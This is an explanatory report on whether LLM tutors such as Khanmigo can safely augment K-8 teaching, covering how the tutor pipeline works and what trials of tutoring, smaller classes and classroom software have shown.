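# Can LLM Tutors Safely Augment K-8 Education?

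## What is an LLM tutor, and what would it mean to use one safely?

An LLM tutor is a teaching product built on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies in ordinary language. The tutor talks with a student, by text or voice, about the student's own work. Developers now offer these tutors to schools in the United States and elsewhere for children in kindergarten to grade 8 (K-8, roughly ages 5 to 14). An early example is Khanmigo, which the US nonprofit Khan Academy launched in 2023 on top of its free library of lessons and exercises.

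Many children in this age range have already tried AI learning tools such as Khanmigo. Common Sense Media, a US children's-media nonprofit, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 31% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 41% of 13- to 15-year-olds had used such a tool at least once. More of the younger group, 58%, had used a general chatbot. When asked which AI they used most, 40% of children named ChatGPT and 4% named an educational tool. The survey left out children under 9, so it doesn't cover kindergarten to about grade 3.

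Schools often have little say in whether children use AI for schoolwork. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), a RAND survey, found that the share of US middle schoolers who use AI for homework rose from 30% to 46% between May and December 2025. Only 9% said their school permits it, K-12 Dive reported. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), a survey of US school principals, found that AI had spread fast, largely as a productivity aid. Much of the AI that children use for schoolwork is therefore not a tutor. A tutor differs from a bare chatbot in the software around the model.

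### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a ten-year-old adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and enters 2/5. The screen marks the answer wrong, and the child types "why is it wrong" into the chat box. The product then sends the model a much longer text, which includes the problem, the correct answer (5/6), the child's answer and the conversation so far. It also includes hidden instructions, which developers call the system prompt, such as to keep sentences short and not reveal the answer. Some products add a worked solution.

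*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens next in Khanmigo, which the researchers help build at Khan Academy. A moderation step first screens the child's message. A second program, the "math agent", then checks the child's math, running it as computer code where needed, and passes any errors to the model. The model writes its reply after these checks. If the child has said that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a good reply might ask whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. A child who notices that adding 1/3 has given an answer smaller than 1/2 is close to finding the mistake.

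The help gets worse if part of that bundle is missing. *Khanmigo Doesn't Love Kids*, an early critique by the math educator Dan Meyer, collected teachers' replies to a student who had graphed a line with the right intercept and the wrong slope. Several teachers praised the intercept and then asked about the slope. Meyer concluded that Khanmigo could not do this because Khan Academy was not sending the student's answer to the model. By 2024 the product did send it. In a talk that year, published by the developer conference AI Engineer, a Khan Academy speaker explained that when a student asks for help with a wrong answer, the model receives the question, the step-by-step solution and what the student entered.

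The worked solution matters too. In *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, reports that a manual review of conversations found more accurate replies when the model had human-written steps, hints and solutions to draw on. Her team also instructed the model to list, out of the student's sight, the ways the student might have reached the answer. These were GPT-4-era models, which made basic arithmetic mistakes. Newer models calculate far better, but inferring a child's thinking from the answer "2/5" is a different task from adding fractions.

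A cautious school would also want a filter on the tutor's replies. Udeshi and colleagues call the screening of student messages their primary guardrail (a design limit on a tutor), and their simplified account of the workflow shows no similar step for replies. England's Department for Education sets out official standards for AI products in schools in *Generative AI* (2026). It expects filters to cover what the product generates as well as what the learner looks for, and to work throughout a conversation, including on misspellings and other languages.

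It also expects the product to record prompts and replies and to alert staff when a child seeks harmful material or discloses something worrying. Teachers should get reports on how long each child used the product and on "offloading", letting the AI do the thinking the exercise was meant to practise. A teacher with 28 children on tablets will probably read most of this after the lesson, if at all.

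Older classroom software, known as computer-assisted learning, shows children messages written in advance. An author who foresaw the 2/5 mistake could write a message about common denominators for every child who typed 2/5. A child who typed an answer the author hadn't foreseen, such as 3/7, would get a generic hint. Khan Academy still offers fixed hints alongside its tutor. They are rigid, but an editor can read every sentence before any child does.

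Nobody can review everything an LLM tutor might say, so developers sample conversations and often use another LLM to score them. Udeshi and colleagues report that their LLM judge for math errors misses 41% of the errors that human experts identify, and their judge for given-away answers misses 29%.

The tutor's behavior also changes whenever a developer replaces one of its parts. When Khan Academy moved the tutor from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the rate at which it gave away final answers fell by about 97%. In a separate experiment, trimming the math agent's guidance cut that rate by 85.5%, and a measure of active student engagement fell by 18%. Students also find new ways to get the answer, which undoes part of each improvement. The Khan Academy team ran more than 40 experiments in five months. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb note in *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* that a tool may have changed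 by the time researchers publish their evaluation of it.

### Supplement, replacement, or help for the teacher

Schools can use this technology in three ways. The most common proposal is for the tutor to supplement lessons, for example by helping students practice fractions after a teacher has taught them. A more radical proposal is for the tutor to replace the lesson, so that children learn new material through the AI. The third is for the AI to help the teacher without talking to the child, for example by drafting a quiz or summarizing homework. Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), in a Stanford review of the evidence, describe a US trial in which teachers received AI summaries of how their classes had done on assignments. Students started and completed more of their work, but class scores did not improve.

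Some products combine AI and human tutoring. In a trial by Google and the education company Eedi, human tutors reviewed each AI-drafted message before a student saw it.

The same LLM tutor can supplement teaching or replace it, depending on what students would otherwise be doing. Thirty minutes with the tutor might come out of silent worksheet time. If they come out of small-group time with the teacher, the school has replaced teaching, even if it bought the product as a supplement. The UK government says, in a statement on the site Parallel Parliament, that AI should enhance high-quality teaching and not replace it. A school can check whether it is following that principle only if someone has recorded how those thirty minutes were used before.

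### What counts as safe

In talk about school technology, "safe" usually means that the product blocks bad content and protects data. That is too narrow for something that teaches. Here a safe use has to pass three tests:

1. Children learn no less than they otherwise would.
2. They do not come to harm in other ways, such as through unsafe content, misuse of their data or emotional dependence on the product.
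3. They do not lose teaching they need.

The English standards are mostly about preventing harm. They cover filtering, privacy and signs of distress, and developers are expected to set time limits and avoid products that pose as people. The standards also cover learning, and the department expects products to offer hints first and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.

That is a sensible design rule, but it is not evidence that children learn. Walker and colleagues describe two trials with different results. Turkish high school students who practised with a hint-based tutor did better on an exam than those who used a general chatbot. But US college students scored higher on a later test when the AI gave the answer and an explanation immediately than when it started with encouragement and hints. Neither trial involved K-8 children. A class could learn less with a product that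 meets every standard than it would have without it, and only a comparison would reveal this.

Whether a tutor passes the learning test depends on what the child would otherwise have had. A child who would have worked with a skilled adult has more to lose than one who would have had a worksheet, so the same tutor can pass in one school and fail in another. A tutor that has no effect on learning also passes, so a school deciding whether to pay for one needs to ask for more than safety.

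The test about lost teaching is needed because exam scores can miss the loss. Barnard and colleagues argue that the most useful question about any AI tool is whether it gives students more access to experiences that research has linked to their development, such as personalized instruction, substantive discussion and sustained relationships with educators. A seven-year-old could keep up in arithmetic while talking with adults much less than before, and a spring math test would not detect the change.

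### How to read a trial

The learning test needs a fair comparison, ideally from a randomized controlled trial (RCT), in which researchers assign students, classes or schools by chance to the tutor or to a comparison group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A quasi-experiment compares similar groups without random assignment, so hidden differences may remain. Good studies of either kind are scarce. Walker and colleagues count 52 strong causal studies of generative AI in education up to June 2026, and only five of them tested student-facing tools in US K-12 schools.

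Random assignment protects a result only if researchers analyze all participants in their assigned groups. This analysis gives the intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to the program, whether or not they used it. Companies often prefer to report the effect on heavy users, which is nearly always larger.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) shows why a link between using a tutor and scoring higher may not mean that the tutor helped. In this study of an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16, each extra question a pupil answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks on the final test. The estimated benefit kept growing as the researchers narrowed the group to pupils who had answered at least 10, then 20, then 30 questions. They don't treat this as cause and effect, because pupils who answer 30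 questions may simply be keener. Khan Academy's main measures also improve over Thanksgiving and Christmas, which Udeshi and colleagues attribute to more motivated students using the platform when no teacher requires it.

A study's result also depends on what the comparison group was doing. Researchers call this "business as usual", and in schools today it often includes other software. A tutor that adds nothing beyond a good practice program might still produce better results than a worksheet.

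Khan Academy's randomized product experiments included more than 15 million tutoring conversations in six months, by its own count. Because they compare one version of Khanmigo with another, they can show which version is better but not whether children would have learned more without Khanmigo.

Students nearly always do better while using the AI, so learning should be judged by an unassisted test, taken without it. In another US college trial that Walker and colleagues describe, students who mainly had AI draft their essays handed in better essays, but the advantage was gone when they later wrote one unaided. Khan Academy's main measure, next-item correctness, is a modest unassisted test of whether the student gets the next question right in the same session without help. It doesn't measure what the student remembers a month later. It also leaves out children who gave up or asked for help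 again, so a change that affects who carries on could shift the figure without anyone learning more.

Every estimate has a margin of error. When Khan Academy gave its tutor a summary of each student's recent attempts, next-item correctness rose by 3.4%, and the organization put the chance of a real improvement at 97.5%. Udeshi and colleagues report a margin of plus or minus 3.8%, which is larger than the gain. Reassuring results need the same caution. If a trial finds zero effect, plus or minus 0.10 in the units explained next, a loss of 0.10 is still possible.

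### What an effect size means for a child

Those units are standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely test scores spread. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the SD. If the tutored group averages 5 points more and the SD is 50 points, the effect is 0.10 SD. In a sample of students whose scores are more alike, with an SD of 25, the same 5 points would be 0.20 SD, so a narrow sample can make a program look twice as effective.

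If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and the program raises every score by the same amount, a student who starts z standard deviations above the average moves to percentile 100 × Φ(z + d), where d is the effect size and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point. The value of z is 0 for the median student and about −1.28 for a student at the 10th percentile.

| Effect size | Median student moves to about | Student at the 10th percentile moves to about |
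|---|---|---|
| 0.07 SD | 53rd percentile | 11th percentile |
| 0.14 SD | 56th percentile | 13th percentile |
| 0.3 SD | 62nd percentile | 16th percentile |
| 2 SD | 98th percentile | 76th percentile |

An effect of 0.07 SD moves the median child past about three classmates in a hundred. That may be worthwhile if the program is cheap and the effect is real, but parents would not notice it. An effect of 2 SD, often claimed for one-to-one tutoring, would put an average child near the top of the grade.

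Press releases tend to report effects in "months of learning". This figure is the effect size divided by the amount students normally gain in a year, also in SD, and multiplied by the nine or so months of a school year. Yearly gains measured this way shrink steeply with age, from roughly 1 SD in the first grades to roughly 0.3 SD by grade 8. An effect of 0.10 SD therefore becomes about one month for a first grader and three months for an eighth grader, which makes middle-grades products look better even though both students moved the same distance relative to their classmates.

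The unit also suggests that the child has covered the next few months of the curriculum, which the test did not measure. It stops making sense for very large effects, since 2 SD in grade 8 converts to 60 months, or more than six school years.

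## What shortage of teaching are these tutors meant to relieve?

A teacher with 25 children and an hour for math could give each child at most 2 minutes and 24 seconds of individual help. Real lessons leave much less, because the teacher also has to explain the topic, hand things out and keep order. If 20 minutes are left for individual help, each child gets 48 seconds a day, or less than two and a half hours over a 180-day school year. Working out why a child made one mistake with fractions could take longer than the four minutes that child gets in a week.

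A teacher can explain something to all 25 children in a class at once, and many of them need nothing more. The shortage is of time for someone to look at one child's work and respond to it. Schools can buy more of that time by hiring tutors, or by hiring teachers and making classes smaller. If a teacher has 20 minutes for individual help, cutting the class from 25 to 15 raises each child's share from 48 to 80 seconds. A tutor who sees two children for 45 minutes can give each of them more than 22 minutes. By this arithmetic, tutoring looks like a much better buy, and one famous result made it look even better.

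### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, wrote that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigmas". Since no school system could afford a tutor for every child, Bloom challenged researchers to find something cheaper that came close. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called his 2023 talk promoting Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution" and showed Bloom's chart, a hand-drawn illustration that did not plot any data.

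In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, an article for Education Next, University of Texas policy researcher Paul von Hippel re-examined the original evidence. Nearly all of it came from the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary whole-class teaching, to tutoring, or to "mastery learning", in which a class takes a quiz, gets corrections and takes a second quiz. The younger children learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, both new to them. After three weeks, the tutored children did outscore the ordinary classes by about two SD.

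The two SD effect came from a narrow test, which covered three weeks of unfamiliar material, and narrow tests give much larger effects than broad ones. In a 1982 review, tutoring effects averaged 0.84 SD on tests the researchers wrote and 0.27 SD on standardized tests.

Besides a tutor, the tutored children had the corrections and second quizzes, which Burke says gave them about an extra hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning classes had the corrections and quizzes without the tutor and scored about 1.1 SD above the ordinary classes, so von Hippel credits about half of Bloom's effect to testing and feedback. The tutors also had special training and did all the teaching, whereas most school tutoring is added to normal lessons. None of the 96 studies in a large 2020 review found an effect as large as two SD.

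### What tutoring does as it grows

*The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), the final version of that review, pooled 89 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.288 SD, almost the same in reading as in math. That moves the median child to about the 61st percentile, a very good result for a school program. Effects were largest when the tutors were teachers or paraprofessionals (classroom assistants), when children were in the earlier grades, and when sessions took place during school on at least three days a week.

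Most tutoring trials are small, though. In *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) collected 265 randomized trials of human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. In 59% of the studies, the program served fewer than 100 students. They also grouped the trials by the number of students offered tutoring, and the average effect was smaller in each larger group.

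| Students offered tutoring | Average effect | Median student moves to about |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD | 71st percentile |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 63rd percentile |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 60th percentile |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 56th percentile |

Kraft and his co-authors' preferred estimates, which use only US programs and standardized tests, are 0.21 SD for programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. The estimate for the largest programs matters most for policy, because about three-quarters of US public school students live in districts that would need a program of at least 1,000 students. It is also the least certain, since only nine of the trials were that large. Kraft and colleagues later expanded the collection to 282 trials and again found that effects shrank as programs grew.

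Gains from programs run across whole cities, states or countries are smaller still. Kraft and colleagues found that Nashville's program, which served more than 4,000 students by spring 2023, raised reading scores by 0.09 SD but had no average effect in math. England's National Tutoring Programme raised scores in the later primary years by 0.06 SD in math and 0.03 SD in English. Auditors in the Australian state of Victoria found no significant gain from a statewide program. All three evaluations are quasi-experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the randomized trials.

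The largest recent randomized evidence comes from *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Chicago Education Lab and MDRC. The study randomized 17,330 students in 2023–24 across eight partners, including Chicago, Miami and the state of New Mexico. Most of the tutoring was in early reading or middle-grades math. Some students got a standard program that cost about $2,000 per student, usually with four students to a tutor. Others got a cheaper program at about $1,200, often with eight students to a tutor and part of the time spent on practice software.

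The standard program raised scores by 0.055 SD and the cheaper one by 0.085 SD. These are effects on students who took part, so the intention-to-treat effects are smaller. A year earlier, K-12 Dive reported that students in the same project in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia, gained two-thirds of a school year in math.

Bhatt and colleagues think the main problem was that students got too little tutoring. Their benchmark was Saga Education, a nonprofit that had tutored Chicago high school students in pairs every day. Saga's participants received between 34 and 82 hours a year. In 2023–24 the average at the new sites ranged from about 11 to 38 hours. The two ranges aren't quite comparable, because the newer averages include children who never came. Learning per minute looked similar at Saga and the new sites, which suggests that more minutes would have produced larger gains, but the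 sites that delivered more minutes may have differed in other ways too.

Saga's tutoring raised math scores by 0.16 to 0.37 standard deviations and cost $3,500 to $4,300 a student, according to Education Next. Even at $2,000 a student, tutoring a class of 25 would cost $50,000 a year.

Schools were short of tutors as well as money. Congress gave them $190 billion in pandemic relief, and by one estimate that Kraft and his co-authors cite, states and districts spent over $3 billion of it on tutoring. Chalkbeat's *The rise and fall of high dosage tutoring* recounts that Nashville looked for volunteers, retired teachers and college students but ended up relying mostly on its own staff. Teachers had little free time during the day, so many sessions took place before or after school.

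One company in Denver struggled to find qualified tutors. Another tutored by video, which made staffing easier, but students often missed sessions. In a December 2022 federal survey, 37% of US schools said they offered high-dosage tutoring, and only a fifth of those strongly agreed that they could provide it to every student who needed it.

### What smaller classes do

The evidence for smaller classes starts with an unusually good experiment, Tennessee's Project STAR. From 1985, researchers randomly assigned children in 79 schools to small classes, regular classes, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. Small classes had 13 to 17 children and regular ones 22 to 25, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Case for Smaller Classes* (2019). The children stayed in their assigned type of class from kindergarten to grade 3 and then went back to regular classes. In total, 11,571 children took part,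 according to Dynarski, Hyman and Schanzenbach's *Effect of Childhood Investments on Postsecondary Attainment*.

*Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions* (Krueger, 1997) found that children in small classes scored about 4 percentile points higher after their first year and gained about 1 more point in each later year. The effect was larger for minority children and those on free lunch. Dynarski and colleagues later traced the children into adulthood and found that small classes had raised college attendance by 2.7 percentage points, and by 7.3 points in the poorest third of schools. Many children left or joined the experiment partway through, which makes the estimates for later grades less reliable, but Krueger's main result held when he checked for this.

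The aides had little effect on achievement, even though a second adult in the room should mean more attention for each child. This is a small reason to doubt that adding attention by other means will raise achievement.

California tried to give nearly every young child the smaller classes that STAR had given a few thousand. In 1996 the state began paying schools to cut kindergarten to grade 3 classes from about 30 children to 20, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year. Schools created 25,000 teaching posts in two years and filled many of them with people who had no experience or certification. Some experienced teachers left schools in South Central Los Angeles for new openings in richer areas.

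California had no statewide test scores from before it cut class sizes, so Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, compared grades within the same school as their class sizes changed from year to year. Cutting a class by ten children raised scores by about 0.10 SD in math and 0.06 SD in reading. These are SDs of school averages, which vary less than individual children's scores, so the gains would be smaller in the student-level SDs used for tutoring.

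Having a first-year teacher, rather than one with at least two years' experience, lowered scores by 0.10 SD in math and 0.07 SD in reading. For a child who got both the smaller class and a novice teacher, the two effects therefore roughly cancelled out. In an earlier version of the work, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, Jepsen and Rivkin found that weaker teaching offset part of the gain, and sometimes all of it, in schools serving mostly Black students. The harm was probably temporary, since the share of inexperienced teachers returned close to its old level within a few years.

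Research from Israel raises a different doubt. Israeli schools follow a limit of 40 children to a class, known as Maimonides' rule after the medieval scholar. If a grade has r children, the rule predicts an average class size of

r ÷ (int((r − 1) ÷ 40) + 1)

where int drops the fraction. A grade of 40 stays together in one class. A grade of 41 splits into two classes of about 20. Whether a grade has 40 children or 41 is close to luck, so comparing the two comes near to an experiment. Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy used this method in 1999 on test scores from 1991 and found gains from smaller classes about as large as STAR's.

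Twenty years later they repeated the analysis with two co-authors and much more data, and the effect was gone. *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (Angrist, Lavy and colleagues, 2019) used the scores of 240,310 fifth graders tested between 2002 and 2011. In the 1991 data, each extra child in a class had lowered scores by about a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. In the new data, the estimates ran from −0.03 to 0.03 points. Given the margins of error, making a class ten children smaller would raise scores by about one point at most.

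The new data also had more schools than expected with just over 40 children in a grade. Schools get more money for an extra class, and some had evidently pushed their enrollment past 40 to get it. Angrist and colleagues therefore used birthdays to calculate how many children each grade should have had. The estimated effect of class size was still near zero, though less precise. They looked for reasons why class size might have stopped mattering, such as extra staff paid for by parents or more test preparation, but could not confirm any. They now regard their own 1991 result as the unusual one.

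The case for smaller classes is strongest in the early grades, for poorer children, and when the new classes get competent teachers. Smaller classes are also expensive, and New York City is now learning how much they cost.

### New York's attempt

A 2022 state law requires New York City to cap classes at 20 children in kindergarten to grade 3 and 23 in grades 4 to 8. The old limits were 25 in kindergarten, 32 in grades 1 to 5 and 33 in grades 6 to 8 (NYC Independent Budget Office, *A Slow Start*, 2025). The NYC Comptroller (2025), the city's chief financial officer, estimated that the extra teachers would cost $1.04 to $1.14 billion a year once the caps apply in full.

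The buildings cost far more. In an earlier letter to state leaders, the NYC Comptroller cited a city School Construction Authority estimate of $22.3 to $26.8 billion for full compliance. A school with no spare classrooms can't split a class even if it hires more teachers.

In June 2026 New York City published a plan that moved full compliance with the class size law to 2030, two years later than the law originally required. Fordham (2026) reported in *NYC unveils class size plan, delays full compliance to 2030* that the obstacles were cost and space. New York City Public Schools (2026) announced another $1.5 billion for construction and $244 million for hiring teachers in the 2027 fiscal year.

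The teachers' union, the UFT (2026), accepted the delay in return for a firmer building schedule. It also won an $8,500 bonus for teachers in exempted schools whose classes stay above the cap. The NYC Independent Budget Office's *Teacher Bonuses Could Cost Up to $21 Million* (2026) estimates that at least 2,463 teachers will qualify.

In November, New York City said that 73% of its classes were within class size limits. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC says it's meeting class size targets. But there's a catch* (2026), the city met that year's target only because lawmakers had lowered it and the city had changed which classes count.

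### The case for cheap attention

Schools struggle to find enough adults for tutoring or smaller classes, and smaller classes also need more rooms. LLM tutors are appealing because they need neither the extra adults nor the extra rooms. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* disputes the usual argument for them, which is that Bloom showed one-to-one teaching is best, schools can't afford a human tutor for every child, and technology should therefore provide one.

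The case for LLM tutors doesn't depend on effects as large as Bloom's. A tutor that delivered 0.1 SD for a few dollars would be much better value than a $2,000 program that delivered 0.055 SD. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) make a careful version of this case in *One Click Away*, and Philip Oreopoulos also worked on both the Nickow review and the Chicago trials. A human tutor spots a student's particular mistake, explains the step the student missed and adjusts the next problem. An LLM can attempt the same things, and each extra exchange costs almost nothing. Oreopoulos and Low put the cost of Khan Academy with Khanmigo at about $15 per student per year, or $375 for a class of 25, in the Tennessee middle schools where they tested it.

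The $15 is not directly comparable with the $2,000, however, because the Tennessee students used the software in remedial sessions that their schools already ran and staffed. Students met in groups of about four to eight, with a teacher or specialist in the room. A school that had to create and staff these sessions would pay much more.

### What the case assumes

To replace a tutor or a smaller class, the software has to supply the part of a teacher's attention that makes children learn. The hopeful view is that this is mostly feedback, where someone notices a mistake and says something useful about it. Experiments by Bloom's own students give this view some support, since their mastery-learning classes gained about 1.1 SD from corrections and second quizzes, without a tutor.

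Research on video tutoring supports the same conclusion. *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, a review by the Stanford-based National Student Support Accelerator, notes that tutors form weaker relationships with children on screen than in person, but that learning gains are similar.

Other findings in the same review suggest that the relationship also helps get children to turn up and try. Students in a statewide program were less likely to miss school on days when they had tutoring. In one experiment, attendance at tutoring sessions rose when tutors and students began with a short activity about their shared interests. Children also missed more sessions when the tutor was on a screen. A seven-year-old may work through a dull page to please a particular adult, but a child probably wouldn't mind disappointing software, even if it gives praise.

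The other big assumption is that children will ask for help. A human tutor sitting beside a child sees the pencil stop and says something, but most chat tutors have waited for the child to type. In Tennessee, where students had to attend sessions with Khanmigo one click away, 96% messaged it at least once. But the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and the rest were mostly bare answers and clicks on suggested prompts.

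Human tutoring can go unused too. After the pandemic, many districts bought on-demand human tutoring. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, most students never used it, and those with the greatest need were often the least likely to. Khan Academy has since redesigned its product so that the tutor starts automatically during practice, but children still have to think about its questions.

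The least discussed assumption is that schools have time for tutoring. Staff at the Chicago project's schools said the school day had too many competing demands to fit in the planned tutoring, even when they had tutors. AI tutoring would have to fit into the same timetable, however cheap it is.

### Will schools use the tutors to justify larger classes?

If software can stand in for a teacher's attention, a district short of money may question paying for small classes. A school with 300 children needs 12 teachers for classes of 25, but only 10 for classes of 30. Giving every child a $15 tutor costs $4,500, a small fraction of two salaries. The district would save this money whether or not the tutor taught the children anything, so the fear that tutors will lead to larger classes deserves to be taken seriously.

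A clear case of what people fear would be a district that raised its class-size limit, or left teaching posts empty, and gave the AI tutor as its reason. New York is not such a case. The city's delay came from the price of teachers and buildings, and in September 2026 New York City Public Schools announced a moratorium on generative AI in its classrooms. But the delay does show how easily a promise about class size can slip when money is short, even with a state law behind it.

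Such a district could cite the Israeli results, or California's novice teachers, to argue that a good teacher with 30 children and a software tutor does as well as a beginner with 20. That might be true in some places, but none of the trials described here compared an AI tutor with a smaller class, so the district would be guessing. Poor and minority children, who gained most from small classes in Tennessee, would have the most to lose if the guess were wrong. If they are also the children furthest behind, the record of on-demand tutoring suggests that they would be among the least likely to start a chat with the tutor.

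## What have controlled trials of classroom software shown?

Schools were buying computer-assisted learning programs with prewritten hints long before chatbots existed. Researchers have tested these programs in large randomized trials, with thousands of children in ordinary classrooms. Several of the trials are discouraging, but they don't support the common claim that educational technology simply failed.

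### The US government's national trial

The No Child Left Behind Act, the main US school law of the 2000s, required the Department of Education to test whether classroom software raises achievement. The department invited companies to submit products and chose 16 of the 160 it received. It favored products that already had some evidence of effectiveness, and most of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards.

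Mark Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) reported on the first school year of a trial, 2004–05, in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*. They recruited 132 schools, with more poor children than average, and randomly assigned 439 volunteer teachers within those schools to use a software product or teach as usual. Vendors trained the teachers assigned to use software, who could stop using it if they disliked it, as they could in any school that buys it. Students took standardized tests in the fall and spring.

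| Grade and subject | Students | Average use in the year | License per student | Spring score with software | Spring score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 reading | 2,619 | almost 30 hours | about $100 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Grade 4 reading | 2,265 | 7 or 20 hours, by product | about $96 | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Grade 6 math | 3,136 | about 17 hours | about $18 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra, mostly grade 9 | 1,404 | about 15 hours | about $15 | 37.3% correct | 38.1% correct |

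The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 99 with a national average of 50 and an SD of about 21. The largest gap, in grade 6 math, is therefore about 0.07 SD. None of the four gaps was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced differences this large.

Observers saw students in the software classes working on their own more often, and teachers lecturing less and helping individual students more. If a shortage of individual help is what holds children back, their scores should have gone up. Tennessee's classroom aides were similarly disappointing. About nine in ten teachers still said they would use the software again, so a teacher's enthusiasm is poor evidence that children are learning more.

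The first-year results may have reflected teachers' inexperience with the software. Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) followed 115 of the teachers into another year, with new students, for a second report under the same title. The software's effects improved in algebra and did not change significantly in reading. In grade 6 math, the effect was already negative among these teachers and got significantly worse.

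The second report also gave separate results for ten products. Only LeapTrack, a grade 4 reading program from LeapFrog, had a statistically significant effect, a gain of 1.97 points or about 0.09 SD. Even that may be luck, because if none of the ten products worked, there would still be roughly a 22% chance that at least one would look significantly better than ordinary teaching.

The other nine results don't prove the products were useless, however. Larson Pre-Algebra, a grade 6 math program, had a larger estimated gain than LeapTrack, at 2.37 points, but the margin of error ran from a loss of 0.86 points to a gain of 5.60. The trial showed that software in general was not producing big gains, but it was too small to distinguish a product that adds 0.1 SD from one that adds nothing.

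### Software in the early grades

Four of the ten products taught first graders to read, covering letter recognition, the sounds within words, vocabulary and comprehension. Of the products in the trial, these come closest to a tutor for a six-year-old. Campuzano and colleagues estimated that the best of the four, Destination Reading, raised scores by 1.91 points, with a margin of error from −1.56 to 5.38. Their estimates for Headsprout, Plato Focus and Waterford were all within half a point of zero.

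A standardized test might miss early progress in reading, so in the first year the researchers also tested first graders individually on how quickly and accurately they read words. They found no significant gain on that test either.

In first-year data, Dynarski and colleagues found that first graders gained more from the software in schools with fewer students per teacher. The schools had volunteered and had chosen their own products, so something else about them may explain the pattern. Still, the result is discouraging for schools that hope a software tutor can make up for overcrowded classes.

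The best evidence on math in these grades comes from a trial of Spatial-Temporal Math, a program that schools use alongside their normal lessons. Rutherford, Farkas and colleagues randomly assigned 52 low-performing schools to use it in grades 2 and 3, to use it in grades 4 and 5, or to carry on as usual. They found a negligible effect.

### Cognitive Tutor: a gain in algebra and a loss in geometry

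Cognitive Tutor was the most sophisticated of the older programs. Its publisher, Carnegie Learning, sells it as a full course, with about three periods a week of textbook work in class and two in a computer lab. The software chooses each student's work using a detailed model of how students think through algebra problems. In principle, a student moves on from a topic only after mastering it.

John Pane and colleagues at the research organization RAND randomly assigned middle schools and high schools to adopt the Cognitive Tutor algebra course or keep their existing one. They followed the schools for two years, with new students each year. Official summaries give different numbers of schools. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* lists 54 high schools and 68 middle schools. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016),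 a review by the US government's service for grading education research, counts 73 high schools with 11,066 students.

In the first year, students in the two groups of schools did about equally well. In the second year, students in the Cognitive Tutor high schools scored about 0.2 SD higher, enough to move the median student to the 58th percentile. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because there were fewer students.

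Teachers may have needed a year to learn the course, which would explain why it seemed to work better in the second year. But Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, analyzed the software's logs and found that students frequently moved on from a topic without having mastered it, and that this happened more in the second year. So the apparent improvement did not come from schools starting to use the software as its designers intended.

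The second-year gain is also less certain because it was no longer significant after the What Works Clearinghouse adjusted for multiple comparisons. Pane's team had made separate comparisons for two years of students, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. Education Week (2013) raised a different concern, about how well random assignment had balanced the groups at the start, although the official reviewers judged the high school students similar enough to compare. The result is encouraging for algebra but far from settled.

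The geometry version of the course did worse. Pane and colleagues tested it over three years in eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland. Each teacher taught one class with Cognitive Tutor and one with the standard curriculum, so a few very good teachers could not tilt the result. Among the 669 students analyzed, those in the Cognitive Tutor classes scored significantly lower on the district's geometry test. The What Works Clearinghouse puts the loss at 8 percentile points for an average student, as large as the algebra gain. Many students dropped out of the study, which weakens it, but the students who remained in the two groups had started out alike.

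The algebra course probably helped high school students a little, but the geometry course probably set them back, even though the same company made both on the same principles. A brand's record in one subject or grade is therefore not a safe guide to how it will do in another.

### Accelerated Reader: a gain, then nothing

Accelerated Reader is software that tests a child's reading level, suggests books to match, and gives a short quiz after each one. It does not teach reading directly. Children earn points, and teachers can see who is reading what. The program is very popular in England, where the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds school trials, has tested it twice.

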